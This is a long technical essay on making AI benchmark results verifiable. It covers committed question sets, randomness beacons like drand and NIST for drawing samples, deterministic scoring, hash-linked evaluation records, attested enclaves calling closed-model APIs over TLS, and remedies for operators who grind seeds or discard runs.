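Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log called Rekor. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version takes a few seconds to add an entry and returns an inclusion proof. The operator should save this proof because Sigstore periodically freezes a log and starts another. The new version no longer returns a signed timestamp, so the operator has to get one from a timestamp authority (a service that signs a hash together with the current time), such as the one Sigstore runs.

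The timestamp proves that the root came before the seed, but an authority that colluded with the operator could backdate it. In NoCherry, the data holder registers its commitment with several independent servers, and backdating fails if even one of the servers the reader requires is honest. An ordinary operator can get much the same protection by collecting timestamps from two or three unrelated authorities.

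### What the choice of seed is worth

Seed grinding is trying many seeds and keeping the one that gives the highest score. If the model would answer 70% of the whole corpus correctly, an operator who picks the best of 100 samples will report about 78% on average, which is 2.5 standard errors too high.

| Seeds tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
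| 1,000,000 | 85% |

Grinding also takes little compute. Testing 100 seeds by running each sample would take 20,000 queries, but the operator can put all 10,000 questions to the model once, store the marks, and look up the score for any seed in a fraction of a second. Testing a million seeds then takes hardly more work than testing a hundred. A reader who sees the 78% with its usual margin of six points will conclude that the model's true score is between 72% and 84%, when it is actually outside that range. This can happen even though the corpus matches its root, the seed does select those 200 questions, and every mark is correct.

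An enclave doesn't prevent grinding even if it draws its own random seed, because the operator can restart it until it draws a favorable seed.

Using the published corpus root as the seed would let the operator influence the sample. Before publishing the root, the operator can reorder the questions or add a dummy one, recompute the root, and repeat until the sample suits. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for checking inference on decentralised networks, several participants each post a root, and the seed is the hash of all the roots together. The paper treats this seed as unpredictable to every participant when they commit. Unless something hides the roots until all are in, that seems wrong for the last participant to post, who can see the other roots and try out candidates for its own, as a lone operator always can.

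### Where a randomness beacon gets its values

The seed should come from a source the operator doesn't control, at a time the operator named in advance. A randomness beacon is a public service that releases a fresh random value on a fixed schedule.

The best known is drand, a network of independent servers. drand's *Cryptography* explains how it works. During setup, the servers jointly create a key pair so that each gets a share of the private key and none ever holds the whole. In every round, each server uses its share to produce a partial signature on the round number. Once a threshold number of servers have published theirs, anyone can combine them into a full signature, and the hash of that signature is the random value. The scheme allows only one valid signature per message, so the result is the same whichever servers took part, and nobody can choose among several outcomes.

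If enough servers colluded to reach the threshold, they could sign future round numbers early and learn the values in advance. They couldn't change the values, but an operator working with them could try different versions of its corpus until a value it already knew produced a favorable sample.

The drand network quicknet releases a value every three seconds, and drand's *quicknet is live* (2023) gives its start time. Round *r* is released 1,692,803,367 + 3(*r* − 1) seconds after the beginning of 1970, so noon UTC on 1 December 2026 was round 34,441,012. Anyone can calculate a round's number weeks ahead. The sampling depends on no value appearing early, and Karamuk and colleagues saw none do so when they polled two public relays for 240 rounds.

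NIST, the US standards institute, runs a more conventional beacon. Every 60 seconds it publishes a "pulse" of 512 random bits with a number, a timestamp, a signature and the hash of the previous pulse, so NIST can't rewrite an old pulse unnoticed. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each pulse combines the output of at least two random number generators. NIST still labels the service a beta.

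Users of this beacon have to trust one agency and its staff. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) discusses the risk that an insider calculates pulses in advance. The format it describes lets users combine several beacons of the same design, so that the result is sound if any one beacon is honest.

An operator can get a similar effect by hashing a NIST pulse together with a drand value published a few minutes later. A corrupt insider at NIST would have to publish the pulse before knowing the drand value, and colluding drand servers would know their own value but not the pulse. For an ordinary benchmark, drand alone is enough.

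### Committing to the draw and making it

Kelsey and colleagues insist that the user of a beacon specify everything about the draw in advance. The invented operator therefore writes a statement containing the corpus root, the hash of the sampling program, the number of questions to draw, the beacon and round, and a rule for what happens if the beacon fails in that round. The failure rule must be exact, because "we'll use another round" would let the operator choose among seeds. The operator publishes the statement's hash with a timestamp and waits for the round.

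```
BEFORE ROUND r
  H = SHA-256(statement)           publish H and timestamp it

AFTER ROUND r
  Z = SHA-256(H || beacon value of round r)      the seed
  V = SHA-256(0x00 || Z)
  A = [0, 1, ..., 9999]            positions in the frozen corpus
  for j = 0 to 199:
      y = SHA-256(0x01 || V || j as 8 bytes)     read as an integer
      k = j + (y mod (10000 - j))
      swap A[j] and A[k]
  sample = A[0], ..., A[199]
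```

The loop is the first part of a Fisher–Yates shuffle, a standard way to put a list in random order. Each turn picks a position not yet chosen and moves it to the front, so the 200 chosen positions are always distinct. The two lines with prefixes follow Kelsey and colleagues' recipe for stretching a short seed into many numbers. Taking a remainder favours some positions slightly, but with 256-bit numbers and 10,000 items, the bias is far too small to matter. Karamuk and colleagues use 64-bit numbers and discard the few that would cause bias.

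Including H ties the seed to this statement. The program should read the round from the statement instead of having someone type it twice. In a worked example, Kelsey and colleagues name a February 2019 pulse in the statement but derive the seed from a July 2018 pulse.

When an operator has not published its statement in advance, Kelsey and colleagues recommend a default pulse, at noon UTC and preferably on the first of the month, so that nobody can suspect the operator of having tried many pulses. With quicknet, that suspicion would be reasonable, because an operator who names the round afterwards can choose from 28,800 seeds for each day it looks back.

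The round should be at least a day ahead, since evaluators rarely need a sample within seconds. NoCherry is built for speed, so it uses a value only two rounds away, which leaves the data holder between two and five seconds to reach every server. In tests where the software relied on a public relay to identify the current round, 30% of submissions arrived too late.

The operator should start as soon as the value appears. If the corpus is public, the model vendor can compute the same 200 positions and could prepare answers given a few hours.

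### Several statements, or none that count

A beacon doesn't stop an operator from publishing 100 statements for the same round, each with the questions in a slightly different order. Each statement produces its own sample, and the operator can show readers only the best one, so it is back to 78%.

Karamuk and colleagues calculate the odds for an audit in which a company has 1,000 items, ten of them flawed, and must reveal 100. With one draw, the company reveals no flawed items 35% of the time. If it can secretly register five commitments and present the most favorable, that rises to 88%. They propose naming each audit in advance and having the servers accept only one commitment per name. This works only if someone also controls who may register, because signing keys are free and a company could register under a new one each time.

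A transparency log can expose duplicates only if someone looks for them. The new version of Rekor has no search index, so finding an operator's other statements requires running software that monitors the log. More simply, the operator can announce the statement publicly, or send it to a known critic, before the round. Readers can then ignore any statement they first hear of afterwards.

The operator may also abandon a draw. If it has already marked the full corpus, it knows the score seconds after the beacon value appears, and can report a technical fault and schedule a new round. Karamuk and colleagues treat a registered commitment without complete results as a failed audit, and accept that a genuine crash will sometimes fail an honest company. An evaluation can be more lenient, since a crashed program can start again with the same statement and will draw the same 200 questions. Readers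 should object only to a new seed. (An operator can also finish a run and then discard it, which is a matter for the record of the whole pipeline.)

### When an enclave is worth the trouble

If the corpus and the seed are public, an enclave adds very little to these two steps. Karamuk and colleagues needed a fifth of a second on a laptop to commit to 100,000 items, and at most a quarter of a second to verify a receipt, including the selection. A reader who verifies the receipt doesn't have to trust a chip maker. Cankaya's scheme in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* also relies on random challenges to data that one side has committed to. It is designed for checking a treaty between rival states, where neither side would trust the other's chips.

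With a secret corpus, anyone can still compute the selected positions, but outsiders can't see whether the text sent to the model is the text the operator committed to at those positions. One solution is for the operator to open the 200 questions after the run, with their salts and inclusion proofs, and to count any question the operator can't or won't open as a failure. Each evaluation then makes 2% of the corpus public, and after ten independent draws about 18% is public.

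If even the sampled questions have to stay secret, an enclave is the practical choice. The program inside holds the corpus and the salts, checks each selected question against the root, sends it to the model, and signs a record of what it did. (A closed model's vendor may still see the questions, a problem that the 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tried to solve.)

An enclave is also useful when someone has to clean the data privately. Suppose the questions come from 12,000 hospital case notes, and a program removes names, drops duplicates and keeps 10,000. Readers aren't allowed to see the notes, so they can't repeat the work, but they can read the program. The enclave can sign a statement that this program turned the files with one root into the files with another. Schnabl and colleagues use the same pattern to show that a compressed model was made from a particular original. The hospital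 should commit to the raw notes before the program runs, because otherwise the operator could choose which notes to feed in.

The remaining case is work that takes too much computation to repeat. Searching terabytes of web text for copies of the questions might qualify, but hashing doesn't, since Karamuk and colleagues hash 10 GiB in 25 seconds. Another example is a filter that uses a language model to judge each item. Such a filter may give slightly different results on different hardware, so an honest rerun may not match the original. In that case, an attestation report from the original run is better evidence than a rerun.

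Labour accounts for most of the cost of using an enclave, because getting the reproducible build and the release policy right takes far longer than writing the sampling program.

### Honest mismatches and restarted enclaves

Recomputation can easily fail even when nobody has tampered with anything. A program that reads files in the order the operating system lists them can select different questions on two machines with identical folders. Library functions can also change between versions. The statistics language R changed its default sampling method in version 3.6.0, so the same seed can pick different items before and after the upgrade. Kelsey and colleagues require the program to be entirely deterministic, and the safest way to ensure that is to write the few lines of shuffle code directly instead of calling a library.

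These errors are hard to distinguish from fraud because both produce the same mismatch. Cankaya points out that a treaty check deters less if a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction, but that the agreement collapses if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. An operator can avoid most such disputes by having an outsider rehearse the whole procedure with an old beacon value before the real round.

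Enclaves also introduce the risk that the host will roll back saved data. An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so a program that needs to keep data across restarts must store it in an encrypted file on the host. After a restart, the host can return an older copy. The encryption shows that the enclave wrote the file, but not that the file is the latest version. Schnabl and colleagues consider such rollback attacks, but omit replay protection from the protocols printed in their paper.

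A rollback does little harm to the sampling step, which derives everything from the statement and the beacon value and so will select the same 200 questions again. It can do more harm in the next step, when the program questions the model. If the program allows one attempt per question and keeps the count in its saved file, the operator can restore the file from before the run, have the program ask every question again, and keep whichever set of replies scores higher. To expose this, the program can wait to send the first question until it has an inclusion proof for a new entry in a public log, so that a second run leaves a second entry.

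### What a frozen corpus leaves open

Karamuk and colleagues limit their guarantee to the committed set and leave it to others to establish that it was the right set. In the invented case, the model gets 3,000 of the 10,000 questions wrong. If the operator deletes 1,000 of those before freezing the corpus, the model's true score rises from 70% to 78% (7,000 out of 9,000). This gains as much as grinding 100 seeds, and the operator can then use a beacon and an enclave honestly. The best protection is for someone with no stake in the score to write the corpus, or at least for the operator to publish the rules for including questions before it collects any.

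Opening the sampled questions lets readers check their quality, but readers can reliably find only widespread faults in a small sample. If the answer key is wrong for 50 of the 10,000 questions, a sample of 200 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them.

The hash of a pirated textbook looks like any other hash, so neither a commitment nor an attestation report shows that the operator obtained the material lawfully.

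Neither a timestamp nor a beacon value shows that the model never trained on the questions. A timestamp proves that the questions existed by a certain date, but ruling out training requires showing that they were not in circulation before a certain date. A recent beacon value in the statement proves only that the statement is new, and the questions in it may be years old. Searching the training data for copies would be more direct, but Karamuk and colleagues point out that the usual checks for overlapping text miss rephrased questions. An attested search of the vendor's files, if the vendor allowed one, could miss them too.

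## Scoring the answers and linking the steps into one record

Once the model's 200 replies are on disk, the operator has to score them and tie the score to the frozen corpus. The next section covers how the replies get there. Scoring is easy to prove if it is deterministic, meaning the same replies always get the same score. Exact matching is deterministic, and so is picking out the letter of a multiple-choice answer. For programming questions, the scorer runs the model's code against unit tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should. This is nearly deterministic in a pinned container, where a hash fixes every file the tests use.

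Anyone with the replies and the scoring program can repeat this kind of marking, so an enclave adds little if the operator releases the replies. It is useful when the replies must stay secret, for instance because they repeat questions from a private exam.

### What a parsing rule is worth

Models seldom reply with only the answer, so the scorer has to find it in the surrounding text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, stored one set of replies from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, then scored those replies under each of three rules.

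| Rule for finding the answer | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.4% |
| Number after a "####" marker | 1,159 | 87.9% |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.6% |

The phrase rule did badly because it often extracted an intermediate number from the working. All three rules look reasonable as written, and an enclave would sign the total from any of them.

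Replies that the scorer can't read cause bigger distortions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* found that on one cybersecurity task, the model Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. The benchmark's own code leaves out unreadable replies, so it reports 100%, while counting all the questions gives 0.2%. On another benchmark, every request to GPT-5.4 failed because the benchmark set a limit of five tokens (word fragments) and the API required a limit of at least 16. The scorer searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few that happened to be correct, and gave the model 0.3%. With a valid limit, the model scored 81.4%.

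These failures also affect some models and languages much more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on one multiple-choice science test, a pattern-matching parser had a failure rate of 98% for the smallest EuroLLM model and zero for the next size up. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the parser failed on 98% of one small model's Korean replies but only 13% of its English ones. That study marks such replies wrong, on the grounds that following the requested format is partly a language skill. This is defensible, but a reader who sees only the Korean score can't tell whether the model struggled with the questions or the format. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, some models rose 200 places or more on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, when it adopted a better checker for mathematical answers.

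The operator should put the parsing rule in the statement it publishes before the beacon round, and report the number of unreadable replies next to the score. It can test the rule beforehand on hand-marked practice replies, as Verma recommends.

### Marks that change on a second run

Even with a fixed rule, a reader who reruns the scorer may get different marks.

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a program adds fractions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly higher than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). If a question gives partial credit and the pass mark is "more than 0.6", the same reply can pass or fail depending on the order. Programs that add in parallel may use a different order each time. Whole-number marks avoid the problem because adding them requires no rounding.

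Number formats also cause scoring errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) points out that a widely available scoring script for a multilingual mathematics test treats a full stop as a decimal point in every language. The script then drops the zeros after it, so a German reply of "1.000", meaning one thousand, becomes 1. The script makes this error on every machine, but a function that follows the computer's regional settings can read the reply as 1,000 on one machine and as 1 on another.

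Unit tests depend on much more of the machine. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) lists outside services, time-sensitive checks, race conditions and random data as common reasons that tests pass or fail unpredictably. It runs each test suite three times and excludes any test whose result varies. An operator should run and exclude tests this way before freezing the corpus, since dropping tests after seeing the replies is another way to choose a score.

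Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, measured how stable this kind of scoring is. They reran the tests behind 1,929 recorded verdicts on code written by a self-improving AI system, using pinned containers, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two verdicts varied between the four-processor runs, and only those two changed on the slower setting. No run hit its time limit. A tighter limit would have made speed matter more, so it's best to set limits far above the normal running time.

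The reruns by Ding and colleagues disagreed with the original record on 23 verdicts. Nine came from tests that fetch a web page, which the sealed containers couldn't reach. Another seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. The remaining seven, all on one task, had no identified cause and did not recur on a second machine. When they used rebuilt versions of the container images, 16 verdicts changed, or 0.8%. At that rate, one or two marks out of 200 would change, so a reader who expects an exact match would still see a mismatch. The operator should therefore pin the image by its hash, because a name can later point to a rebuilt copy.

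Packages that a test downloads while it runs are a common weak point. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks on two popular coding benchmarks that broke because a package had changed since the task was written, or because the package server limited the number of downloads. Cutting off the network and supplying the packages in advance prevents both problems, but it can bias the scoring against solutions that need different packages from the reference solution. In a hand-picked set of cases, Ding and colleagues supplied only the reference solution's packages, and 6 of 15 solutions that had previously passed then failed. All six passed once they had their own packages.

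Coding agents' scores vary more than this. Infrastructure settings alone can move them by several percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). An agent solves the task inside the container, so memory and time limits can change what it writes as well as how the scorer marks it.

### When the scorer is itself a model

Essays and other open-ended answers have no fixed answer to match, so operators often use a language model, called a judge, to score them. Running a judge is inference, so it is as hard to prove as running the model under test.

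An operator can rely on a judge model without thinking of it as one. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a scorer for multiple-choice tests that tries a series of text patterns, then uses GPT-4o mini to identify which letter the reply contains. If the two results differ, the scorer uses the one from GPT-4o mini. Every mark therefore depends on a model running on OpenAI's servers, even though the task looks deterministic.

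Some multiple-choice tests are scored without a written reply, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. Those probabilities exist only while the model is running, so nobody can recompute such a score from stored text. The scores can also be badly wrong. Verma got 77.2% from written answers and 21.1% from probabilities with the same model and questions, because the chat format didn't reliably put the answer letter where the scorer looked for it.

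If the judge is an open-weight model, the operator can hold the weights and run it in an enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes this for grant applications. The measurement covers the serving program, the weights, the marking criteria and the prompt template. The agency publishes the approved hashes in a transparency log when it adopts its policy, so it can't change the criteria after seeing who applied.

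*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Amazon's and Google's model services do not offer attested inference through their APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any. So if the judge runs behind a vendor's API, the record can't show which model gave the marks, just as it can't show which model wrote the replies.

An attested open-weight judge is usually the better choice for a published score, even if a closed model would mark somewhat more accurately. Its drawback is that the vendor under test can download the same judge and search for phrasings that it scores too highly. The operator can make this harder by naming several judges in its statement and using the beacon value to pick one.

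Having the judge score fewer replies also helps. If a deterministic rule scores 190 of the 200 replies and the judge scores only the ten that the rule can't parse, even a compromised judge can't change the overall score by more than five percentage points.

### The record, field by field

The operator can now assemble the record. The statement from the previous section fixes the corpus root, the sampling program and the beacon round. It should also fix the prompt template, the request settings, and the scoring program with its rule for unreadable replies.

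| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Statement | Its text and its hash H, with proof of when the operator published it |
| Seed source | The beacon, the round, the value it released, and the seed Z |
| Sample list | The IDs of the 200 questions, in the order drawn |
| Exchanges | For each question, a hash of the request, a hash of the response, and the number of attempts |
| Scorer | The measurement *s* of the scoring program |
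| Result | The 200 marks, the total of 140, and the number of unreadable replies |
| Signatures | The enclave key's signature on the final hash, and the attestation report that vouches for that key |

The request hash has to cover everything the program sent, including settings such as the limit on reply length. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with replies limited to eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the shorter limit cut off nearly every reply before the answer.

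If the replies must stay secret, the program should salt these hashes, as it did the corpus hashes, because a one-letter reply is easy to guess.

The hashes then link the fields. Here q1 and a1 are the hashes of the first request and response, and *u* is the number of unreadable replies.

```
H = SHA-256(statement)                           contains the corpus root
L = SHA-256(H || Z || the 200 IDs)               the sample
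X = SHA-256(L || q1 || a1 || ... || q200 || a200)     the exchanges
M = SHA-256(X || s || the 200 marks)             the marking
F = SHA-256(M || 140 || 200 || u)                the result
```

Each line includes the hash from the line above, so a change to one question in the corpus changes H and every later hash down to F. The enclave signs F with its key. The hashes for all 200 exchanges take up about 13 kB.

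If one enclave does all the work, the data passes from step to step in its memory and one attestation report is enough. The links matter more when the steps run separately. Suppose the operator collects the replies on Monday and scores them on Thursday on another machine. Monday's enclave signs a hash of the replies. Thursday's enclave checks that signature and Monday's attestation report, hashes the replies it has received, and starts scoring only if the two hashes match. The record then needs both attestation reports.

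Leaving out a link gives the operator an opening, even if each step has a perfectly good report of its own.

| Missing link | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| From the corpus to the sample | Draw the questions from an edited corpus |
| From the sample to the requests | Ask 250 questions and report the best 200 |
| From each request to its response | Use a reply from a later attempt or a different model |
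| From the responses to the marks | Correct some replies before scoring them |
| From the scorer to the marks | Mark with a more generous program |
| From the result to the attestation report | Attach a genuine report to an invented score |

The last gap is easy to leave by accident, because the report that unlocked the corpus doesn't cover the result.

The operator should also keep the replies themselves, so that a reader who disagrees with the operator's parsing rule can recalculate the score with a different one. X shows that the reader is using the same replies the operator scored.

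### Runs that nobody hears about

Every field in this record could be accurate, and the run could still be the best of ten.

Attestation provides positive commitments, which prove that something happened, for example that this program asked these questions and counted 140 right answers. Proving that nothing else happened would take a negative commitment, which attestation can't provide because an enclave's report covers only its own run, not what the operator did on other machines.

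Developers sometimes overlook that signing individual results doesn't prevent cherry-picking. In *ManaTEE*, Sun and Choi present TikTok's open-source tool for running evaluations in a TEE, and say that everyone needs to be confident that the results weren't cherry-picked. The tool signs each result together with hashes of the model and the evaluation script. That prevents tampering with a result, but nothing in the procedure they describe stops someone from running the script ten times and sharing one result.

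How much an operator gains by discarding runs depends on what it can vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a fixed set of tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points even with the models' randomness set to zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs is about 2.3 points above the average. That is about half the gain from trying ten seeds, because a new seed also changes the questions.

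The gain can be far larger if the operator can also change the prompt between runs. Verma put the same five worked examples before each question in five orders, and Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The statement should therefore include the prompt as well as the seed.

### Ways to expose discarded runs

| Remedy | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
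| Registering each run beforehand | Registered runs without a published result | Runs that nobody registered |
| A public counter | Every start of the attested program | Trial runs with other software |
| A single-use key to the corpus | Any second attempt at the secret questions | Nothing, if the operator has never seen the questions |
| Repeat visits by an auditor | Trial runs that left bills or logs | Runs on accounts the auditor doesn't know about |

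**Registration** takes almost no effort. The operator publishes its statement before the beacon round and promises to report the outcome, whatever it is. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting evaluations that calls for a plan of this kind in advance and complete logs afterwards, including failures and retries. Ding and colleagues published their protocols before collecting data. One protocol required the reference solution to pass every control run. When one reference solution failed once, they reported the whole study as inconclusive instead of dropping that task or repeating the run.

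Two parties who distrust each other can go further and sign the plan jointly, as in an open-source prototype from 2026. The plan lists each step with its exact code, any open-weight model it needs, and the outputs that may leave the enclave. Only a plan that both parties have signed is meant to run. An append-only ledger records each plan, signature, data submission and verdict, but not the data itself. If the enclave flags something, the party concerned can appeal with corrected data. The ledger records every appeal, including rejected ones, so someone who keeps altering the data until it passes leaves a trail. In the invented case, the operator and the university that wrote the questions would both sign the plan, and a second attempt would appear in the ledger. The prototype is only a demonstration so far. Anyone can log in as either party, and a restart may wipe the stored plans.

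A counter has to be kept outside the enclave, because the host can roll back anything the enclave saves. The log entry suggested in the previous section can serve as this counter. Readers count the entries for the statement and should find exactly one. The operator can still put the questions to the model with an ordinary script first, and start the attested program only if it likes the results. No technical measure prevents this when the corpus is public.

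**A single-use key** does prevent it if the corpus is secret. The university releases the key to the questions only once, and the operator can't rehearse because it has never seen them. A policy in AWS's key service releases the key every time the measurements match, so the university must also disable the key after the first release or put a small program in front of the service that counts releases. The enclave must never write the key to disk. If the run crashes, the operator has to ask for the key again, and the university can demand an explanation. This is the best of the four remedies where it applies, though it moves some trust to the university, which could leak the questions or quietly release the key twice.

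**An auditor** with access to the operator's accounts can look for what the other three miss, for example by comparing the vendor's bills with the published runs. If the vendor billed for 2,000 questions and the operator reported one run of 200, the operator would need to explain the difference. The auditor also has to come back, because an operator can change its systems after the first visit. Visits are expensive and depend on people, so they make most sense where the stakes are high or where a model vendor is testing its own models.

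For an ordinary benchmark on a public corpus, registration and a log entry are enough to make cheating awkward, though not impossible.

### A draft standard for inference receipts

Two operators who follow these steps will probably produce records in incompatible formats, because no standard covers the whole record. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard for one part of it. An AIR receipt is a signed file, typically under a kilobyte, that an enclave issues each time it runs a model on a request.

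The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF. Version 02, the latest, is dated 5 July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027. Its author has filed a patent disclosure on the draft, *Borys Tsyrulnikov's Statement about IPR* (2026), so anyone planning to build on it should ask about licensing.

A receipt has 16 required fields, and the draft is unusually frank about how few of them a reader can check.

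| How a reader can confirm the field | Fields |
|---|---|
| By comparing it with data the reader holds | Hashes of the model files, the request and the response |
| By checking the enclave's attestation report | Hash of that report, and the enclave's measurements |
| Only by trusting the software that issued the receipt | Issuer, time, receipt ID, format, model name, model version, policy version, sequence number, running time, peak memory, security mode |

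The hashes fix a request and a response, but they don't show that the model produced that response. To establish that, the reader has to examine the serving program that the measurements identify. The attestation report is usually generated when the enclave starts, so it doesn't show when a particular inference took place.

Each receipt covers one inference. The draft leaves chained steps and receipts for several inferences to future versions, and it has no field for settings such as the randomness of replies. It supports Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX but not AMD's SEV-SNP. It also excludes combined evidence from a processor and a graphics processor (GPU), which is a serious gap because large models normally run on GPUs. A machine with a confidential GPU can issue receipts, but they cover only the processor side, and the draft forbids presenting them as evidence about the GPU.

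In the invented case, only the vendor could issue receipts for the model under test, but an operator that runs its own judge could use receipts for the judge now. The judge's enclave would issue a receipt for each reply the judge marks. The operator would then hash the receipts into M in order, which links them in a chain because the receipt format doesn't. If the scoring program also sends X in the optional nonce field, each receipt is tied to this run and can't come from an earlier one.

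Receipts don't solve the problem of discarded runs. The sequence number restarts whenever the enclave does, and it is informational only in the draft. A transparency log doesn't help with receipts that the operator never submits. Tsyrulnikov suggests mandatory submission, counters or a manifest for each session, but leaves all of these to whoever deploys the system.

The reference software is at the demonstration stage. It runs every check only on Nitro Enclaves. On TDX, including Google's Confidential Space, the proof that the signing key belongs to the enclave is in a separate report. The draft doesn't yet cover that report, so the software treats receipts from those machines as signed log entries without proof that they came from a TEE.

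## Calling a closed model's API from an attested pipeline

The record so far does not cover how the 200 replies were obtained. To get them, the operator's program has to send each question to the vendor, whose machines the operator can't attest. The operator can still attest the program's end of the connection, and needs only an ordinary API account from the vendor to do so.

### A TLS connection that ends inside the enclave

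API traffic travels over TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. When a connection opens, the server presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the server's hostname. The server proves it holds the matching private key, and the two sides agree on fresh session keys that encrypt everything afterwards. If the operator's ordinary machine holds those session keys, the operator can rewrite any reply before scoring it, so the program in the enclave has to make the connection itself.

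1. Get the API key. The key's owner encrypts it in advance, and AWS's key service decrypts it only for the measured image, as it did with the corpus key.
2. Connect. The program opens a connection to the vendor's hostname and checks the certificate. The hostname and the list of trusted certificate authorities are both part of the measured image.
3. Ask. The program sends a question with the frozen prompt template and settings, then waits for the complete reply.
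4. Record. It hashes the exact bytes of the request and the response and adds both hashes to the linked record.

A confidential VM can call the model's API over its own network connection. A Nitro enclave has to go through its parent machine, over a local socket called vsock, which AWS's *Getting started* describes. The operator therefore runs a relay on the parent that passes bytes between the socket and the internet. AWS uses an open-source relay called gvproxy, which gives the enclave what looks like a normal network interface.

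The relay sees only ciphertext, because only the enclave and the vendor's server have the session keys. If the relay changes a byte, the enclave rejects the data. If it diverts the connection to another server, that server can't prove it owns the vendor's hostname.

This last protection fails if the operator adds its own certificate authority to the image, because the operator can then impersonate the vendor. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a similar image to time their software without waiting for a real vendor. They connected the software to a local server and made it trust that server's certificate. The altered image had a different measurement, so a reader who checked the measurement would have rejected the image.

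Their system, AEGIS, protects API routers, which pass customers' requests on to several model vendors. It runs in a Nitro enclave and connects to OpenAI, Google's Gemini and OpenRouter, a commercial router. All 100 test requests to each succeeded. AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, while the model takes about a second to reply. The trusted code is 851 lines long, so a reader can realistically check all of it.

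AEGIS leaves the vendor's API key on the untrusted host, which doesn't endanger the replies. An evaluation has reason to be stricter, because if the university that wrote the questions owns the API account and releases the key only to the enclave, the vendor's bill should list only the attested calls.

The relay still has access to the size and timing of each encrypted message. Xie and colleagues warn that when a reply is streamed, an observer can use this information to infer each token's length and reconstruct text from those lengths. If the corpus is secret, the program should request each reply whole.

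The relay can also cut a connection. If refusals are noticeably shorter than answers, the operator could spot them by size and hold back the last few bytes to try to trigger a retry. The program should therefore count every attempt, as the record already requires, and mark a question wrong after a fixed number of failures.

### What the record proves about the replies

If every check passes, the reader knows that a program with a known measurement sent these exact requests to a server authenticated as the vendor's and received these exact bytes in return.

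This relies on the certificate authorities as well as the chip maker and the TCB. AEGIS accepts any valid certificate for the right hostname, so a compromised authority could issue a false one. Pinning, which means building the vendor's public key into the image, would prevent that. Xie and colleagues decided against it because each routine key change would break the service until someone rebuilt the image. Pinning makes sense for an evaluation that runs for an afternoon, because it doesn't have that problem.

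The record does rule out resellers, because an operator who used one, knowingly or not, couldn't produce a record containing the official hostname. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer official models, and found evidence consistent with deceptive model claims at some of their endpoints. According to Guan (2026), in *AEX*, the same audit traced 17 such services in 187 research papers.

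What happens behind the vendor's server is another matter.

| What the reader might want to know | Why the record can't settle it |
|---|---|
| Which weights answered | The model name in the reply is text that the vendor's server fills in |
| At what numerical precision | A copy with rounded weights gives replies in the same form |
| Whether hidden instructions shaped the answer | The vendor can add them after decrypting the request |
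| Whether filters or routing intervened | The vendor can edit a reply, or send some requests to a smaller model |
| Whether the vendor recognised the test | The vendor sees the questions, the account and the timing |
| Whether the vendor kept the questions | Keeping a copy leaves no trace in the reply |

A vendor can easily recognise a test if the questions are public. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* suggests that a provider could compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks, by exact text or by similarity of meaning, and send only the matches to the genuine model. New secret questions prevent this only the first time they are used, because the vendor could have saved all 200 by the end of the run. The account name may also reveal the test.

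### Why a saved TLS session convinces nobody else

The operator can't replace the enclave by publishing the encrypted session along with its keys, because TLS gives both sides the same session keys. The operator could write a false reply, encrypt it under the vendor's session key, and produce a session that looks exactly like a real one. The server's signature covers only the opening messages, so it shows at most that some conversation took place.

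TLS-notary protocols solve this without a special chip by adding a third party, the notary. The operator and the notary act jointly as the client, using secure multi-party computation, which lets them compute with secrets they don't show each other. Neither holds the complete session keys during the exchange, and the vendor sees an ordinary connection. The operator must commit to the encrypted reply before it can learn enough to forge one, and the notary signs that commitment. The operator can later reveal the questions and replies while hiding the API key.

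A notarised session proves the same thing about the vendor as the enclave does, but the reader has to trust the notary instead of the chip maker. An operator who controls the notary can forge any session. The joint computation is also much slower than ordinary TLS, and it doesn't cover the programs that choose and score the questions. Readers can repeat those steps if the corpus is public, so a notary is then a reasonable choice for anyone who distrusts the chip maker or the cloud. For a secret corpus, an enclave is more practical because it can run all the steps in one place.

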